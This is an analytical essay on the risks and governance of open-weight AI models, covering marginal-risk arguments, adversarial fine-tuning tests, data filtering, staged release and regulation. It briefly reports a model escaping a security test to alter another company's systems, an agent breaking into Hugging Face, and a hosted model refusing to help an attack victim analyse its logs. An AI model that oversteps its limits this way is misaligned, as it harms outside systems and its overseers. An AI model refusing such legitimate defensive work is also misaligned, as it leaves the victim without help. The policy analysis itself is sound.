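Many defenders of open weights accept that nobody can take back a released model but doubt that it matters much. They want to judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and earlier open models. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues set out this test in a 2024 paper on open models, and NTIA applied it the same year. NTIA found that no model then available, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It called the added risk of cyberattacks uncertain.

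That was a reasonable reading of the models of 2024, but it is out of date for cyberattacks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious attackers could do, while also helping defenders. They published the assessment through Anthropic, which sells closed models and has an interest in the conclusion. But Epoch AI's Firefox experiments point the same way, although Ament and colleagues expressly made no claim about whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall.

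Rescorla put the objection in its current form in July 2026, shortly before Z.ai released GLM-5.3. He argued that capable open models were already so widespread that restricting them would not stop criminals, who could easily get one. He would rather limit the damage by securing software and controlling the materials needed for weapons. His argument is convincing for models that people already have, but less so for stronger models that are still unreleased, as GLM-5.3 was when he made it.

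When releases are permanent, the marginal test could also let a long series of small additions make a large change that nobody ever approved. Each published model raises the level of what is already available, so the next one adds only a little. Shevlane and Dafoe anticipated this problem. They thought researchers should disregard the likelihood that someone else will soon publish the same thing and ask instead "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That question works best when the field's members can follow a common rule. When the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, an American developer that holds back may only leave them to supply the market. The marginal test is therefore fair to a single developer deciding alone, but a poor guide for governments that could act together.

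Schneier's April 2026 essay is closer to Rescorla's position than his 2014 article might suggest. He wrote that as people run powerful models on their own machines, AI companies' efforts to monitor and disrupt malicious use will become "increasingly irrelevant". He put his hopes in defenders, who could use AI to find flaws and patch them, perhaps automatically across whole networks, and he did not propose restricting the models. He also wanted software licences to change so that customers could make repairs without waiting for the vendor. He acknowledged that the connected devices he wrote about in 2014 are still the weak point in this plan.

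### Permanence as protection

A model that nobody can withdraw also protects the people who rely on it from losing access. The order that cut off Anthropic's customers in June 2026 could not have cut off a company running open weights on its own machines.

Unpatchable devices have the same advantage, though it gets less attention. In 2017, Lockstate sent a faulty update to its internet-connected door locks that left some customers unable to lock or unlock their doors. An update channel gives the maker power over the product, and the maker can misuse that power or make a mistake. Schneier mentioned the incident as a reason people distrust patches, along with vendors' habit of slipping unwanted features into them.

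Andrew Ng, a prominent advocate of open models, gives another example in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*. An OpenAI agent under test accidentally broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to analyse its records of the attack with a hosted model, which refused on safety grounds. The company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead, which also let it avoid sending passwords and other sensitive data to an outsider. This is one incident, and the provider of the hosted model could in principle have made an exception for a known victim, though a company under attack may not have time to ask for one.

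These benefits go mainly to the people who run the models, while the risk from misuse falls mainly on others. A hospital that depends on a model has good reason to want a copy that no government or supplier can switch off. For most models, this poses little risk to the rest of the public, because the model cannot do much harm whoever uses it. The case for such copies becomes harder to make as models become more useful to attackers, and the hospital may not need the most capable one.

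## What can be done about a model that cannot be fixed after release?

In his 2018 chapter, Schneier described two ways of making technology safe. Makers of aircraft, drugs and medical devices try to "get it right the first time". They test at length and obtain certificates before they sell anything, because a mistake can kill people. Software companies release a product early, see how it fails and repair it quickly, because for most of their history failures did little harm. The two approaches conflict when a dangerous product contains a computer. In 2017, Abbott Labs had to send 465,000 pacemaker patients to a clinic for a security update. Certification can also slow repairs, because a product has to be certified again after every change. Schneier wrote that changing one line of code in an aeroplane can cost more than a million dollars and take a year.

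Schneier thought that neither securing software before release nor patching it afterward was enough alone. Engineers don't know how to build complex software without security flaws, so they have to patch it, but relying on patches is dangerous when a failure can kill. "We need to integrate the two paradigms," he wrote.

The developer of a hosted model can fix it after release, as a software company does. A developer about to publish a model's weights is closer to an aircraft maker, because it cannot count on later repairs reaching every copy. Its job is harder in one respect, because anyone who downloads the model can modify it, whereas airlines fly the aircraft that the manufacturer tested. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.3, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore advise developers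 to judge a model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced outsider could make from it. They also want developers to set a lower limit on dangerous abilities for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

### Testing what others could make of it

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an adversary with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain a finished model extensively but could not build a similar one from scratch. The researchers played this adversary, using OpenAI's training tools. They made one version that refused almost nothing and others trained to be as good as possible at biology or hacking. OpenAI kept all these versions private.

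The biology tests covered errors in laboratory procedures, practical knowledge that scientists seldom write down, and questions about biological threats. The hacking tests used competition puzzles and simulated computer networks. OpenAI wanted to know whether any version reached the level it calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. The researchers compared the versions with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had placed below that level.

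On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3. The hacking version barely improved on the original, and no model, including o3, got through any of the simulated networks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the model had not reached the High capability level in either field.

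This is far more informative than testing a model only as released. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer, and anyone could train that refusal away. But the study measured what an adversary could do with the methods of August 2025, and people can later combine the same weights with better tools and training methods. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that restoring the material OpenAI had filtered out might have made the model more dangerous. OpenAI also chose the test for its own model and decided what counted as passing.

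Few developers have done even this much. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported such a test before release. Cost is probably one reason, since imitating an adversary with millions to spend can cost millions, more than a university laboratory can afford. Tse and colleagues recommend simpler checks for models well below the frontier. This is a sensible saving, because an adversary has little reason to start from a weak model when a stronger one is free.

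### Leaving the knowledge out

A test can show that a model is too dangerous to publish, but it cannot make the model safer. Attempts to remove an unwanted ability through unlearning often leave it recoverable, so some researchers filter the training data to try to prevent the model from acquiring it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They listed technical terms associated with dangerous biology and flagged every document containing at least two of them. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8 to 9 per cent of the total. A milder filter, used in the last phase of training, sent flagged documents to a small classifier, which let about half of them back in. The classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the model.

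The researchers measured biology knowledge that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of the test, while their general knowledge was as good as an unfiltered model's. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology in 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by methods applied after the original training. Training on unrelated text can accidentally undo those other methods, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

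Filtering may work even better when combined with other methods. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical texts, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous ones, and trained the model to do badly on them while it learned everything else. With a model of one billion weights, an attacker needed over twenty times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained without viral proteins became worse at handling those proteins but no worse at others. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging, though the largest had only three billion weights.

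OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company had filtered the training data for hazardous material and cut several biology sources by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that cut. The two did about equally well on biology, so the cut had no substantial effect. This doesn't necessarily contradict O'Brien and colleagues' result, because they removed nearly everything their list could find. Scientific documents repeat one another, so a model trained on half of them can probably still learn the subject. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering matter, but they point out that developers publish too little about their filters to allow precise comparisons.

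Even thorough filtering has a serious weakness, because a model that never learned a subject can still use text about it supplied by a user. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models performed well. Adding another safeguard after training prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the passage. The researchers also concede that 10,000 steps of retraining is a modest obstacle, since their own attack took about 17 hours on two processors. They think attackers may have more trouble obtaining good training text. The harmless collection they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make.

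Filtering seems to work better for biology than for hacking. Casper and colleagues leave open whether a filter can remove an ability closely tied to a useful one, and finding security flaws takes the same skill whether the aim is to fix them or exploit them.

Filtering training data takes little computing, but a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter missed something, and then has to train the model again. A strict filter also removes harmless documents, and a model that knows little virology is less useful to people developing vaccines. Small developers who build on somebody else's model have no say in what it learned.

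### Hosting the model first

In a staged release, a developer gives people access to a hosted model before it publishes the weights. During that time, it can watch how people use the model and correct problems, as a software company would. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, selected security companies tested the model first, then more people got hosted access, and Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Yet Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could still turn Firefox's published fixes into working attacks. Staging can give defenders time to prepare, but it prevents a dangerous model from spreading only if the developer is willing to withhold the weights.

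A developer may also learn about one model during a hosted period and then publish a different one. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that Meta opened its hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 to the public on 9 July 2026. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that the model had broken out of a badly configured security test and altered another company's systems. At the time, Meta was planning to publish the weights of a newer version, 1.2. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the relevant tests whenever the training, the tools or the form of release changes, and publishing version 1.2 would involve more than one of these changes.

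Developers learn little about deliberate misuse from the hosted stage, because users work behind the provider's filters and cannot change the weights, and anyone planning serious harm can wait for the download. Developers can get a more realistic picture by letting customers fine-tune the model on the developer's computers, but a patient attacker will avoid that too.

Staging delays the benefits of openness and requires a hosting service, which commercial developers usually have but a university or volunteer group may not. Casper and colleagues discuss technical half-measures, such as keeping part of the model on the developer's computers, which makes it slower to use, or tying it to special secure hardware, which may be too expensive for small developers. Competition is another obstacle. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) want developers to open a model in stages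 as they demonstrate its safety, but they observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

### What the law can order

Makers of connected devices are starting to face legal duties like the ones Schneier asked Congress for in 2016. Since April 2024, Britain's product security law has banned default passwords shared by every unit of a product. It also requires companies to state how long they will supply security updates, but sets no minimum period.

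The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is more demanding. Its *Article 13 Obligations of manufacturers* (2024) requires manufacturers to handle security flaws for as long as they expect people to use the product. This period must be at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years. A manufacturer that learns its product does not comply must correct it, withdraw it or recall it.

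Most of the Act does not apply yet. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The remaining duties begin on 11 December 2027 (Skadden, *Get Ready*, 2026). Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that these duties generally do not cover products sold before that date unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards. The Act will therefore do little for the old routers and cameras already in people's homes.

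Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission's *Article 93* sets out this power, giving the AI Act's text as of 27 July 2026. The Commission can first have independent experts evaluate the model, under the terms in its *Article 92*, and it can make a provider's promises legally binding. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine.

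The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, the products built around models. Withdrawing a system stops it from reaching more customers, while recalling it means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. The provider of a hosted model could do both by switching the model off. The developer of an open-weight model could withdraw it, at least from its own website, but could not recall it. Article 93 applies to providers, so it does not require a private person to delete a file. It could apply to a company that has modified the model enough to count as the provider of a new one.

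Regulators could instead copy the device law's duty to keep making repairs. If developers of open-weight models had to offer corrected versions for five years, operators could replace a model that leaked their passwords. The duty would not stop misuse, and it would be hard on a small laboratory that publishes one model and moves on to other research. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes open-source software that its makers do not earn money from, and it sets lighter rules for foundations that support open-source software meant for commercial use. A similar exemption would protect non-commercial AI developers from duties they could not afford. It would be harder to defend for the most capable models, because a free model can do as much harm as one that makes money.

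### Download sites and cloud providers

A government can also act through the companies that distribute and run models. MacCarthy wants the United States to ban models that fail a safety review, and argues that a ban could apply to Hugging Face and cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Critics reply that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. He answers that people say the same about gun control, which has improved public safety without removing every gun. The analogy is weak because, unlike a gun, a single surviving copy of a model can supply everyone.

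His argument about cloud providers is stronger. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Someone who has the model file still needs machines to run it, and few people own enough of them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

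To enforce such a ban, a cloud provider would have to know which models its customers were running. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that researchers can sometimes recognise a model's descendants from their weights, but that people can disguise those descendants with some effort. Checking would also mean looking into customers' private work, which hospitals and banks have good reason to resist. Download sites can examine the files they publish, but Casper and colleagues report that even these sites struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. People can run smaller models at home, without a cloud provider.

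Ordering download sites to screen for a model could still slow its spread. The sites would have to pay for the screening, which a small or volunteer-run archive might not be able to afford, and some researchers and defenders would lose a tool they needed. The UK AI Security Institute says a developer can also make a dangerous model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. Most legitimate users would probably switch if the replacement worked as well.

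Foreign hosts are the largest gap in enforcement, because an American order could remove a model from Hugging Face while a site in China continued to offer it. MacCarthy sees foreign companies and computing facilities as the real limit on enforcement, and he wants the United States and China to cooperate against dangerous models. He noted that in August 2026 the American government's voluntary safety reviews apparently did not cover open-weight models.

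### Strengthening the targets

If defenders can repair the systems a model might attack, they do not need to find every copy of the model. These repairs protect equally against open-weight models, hosted models and human hackers. In the Schneier on Security essay on Anthropic's Mythos, Schneier and Raghavan propose that software makers use AI to attack their own products continuously, confirm which flaws are real and test the fixes. They also recommend giving each part of a large system only the access it needs. They expect defenders to gain the advantage "eventually, probably", especially where systems are easy to patch, but warn that "a few years of constant hacks" may come first.

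The plan depends on patches arriving quickly. Schneier and Raghavan write that they may not arrive fast enough for connected cars, electrical transformers, refrigerators and lampposts, or for old banking and airline systems. A power company can follow their advice to put such equipment behind a strict firewall, but a household that has never updated its router is unlikely to maintain one for its refrigerator. Somebody else, such as the internet provider, would have to do it and pay for it.

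The Cyber Resilience Act may do more about the misuse of AI models than the recall power in the AI Act, though it was written for another purpose, because a device that its maker keeps patched is harder for a misused model to break into. The benefit will come slowly, as people replace old devices, and manufacturers can stop fixing flaws when the support period ends.

Biological risks need different defences. Tse and colleagues suggest requiring companies that make DNA to order to check the sequences their customers request. They also think a developer should consider how well society can withstand misuse before deciding whether to publish a model. That is reasonable, but defences differ between countries, while published weights are available everywhere. A developer that judges the risk by a rich country's hospitals and security teams may also endanger countries that lack them.
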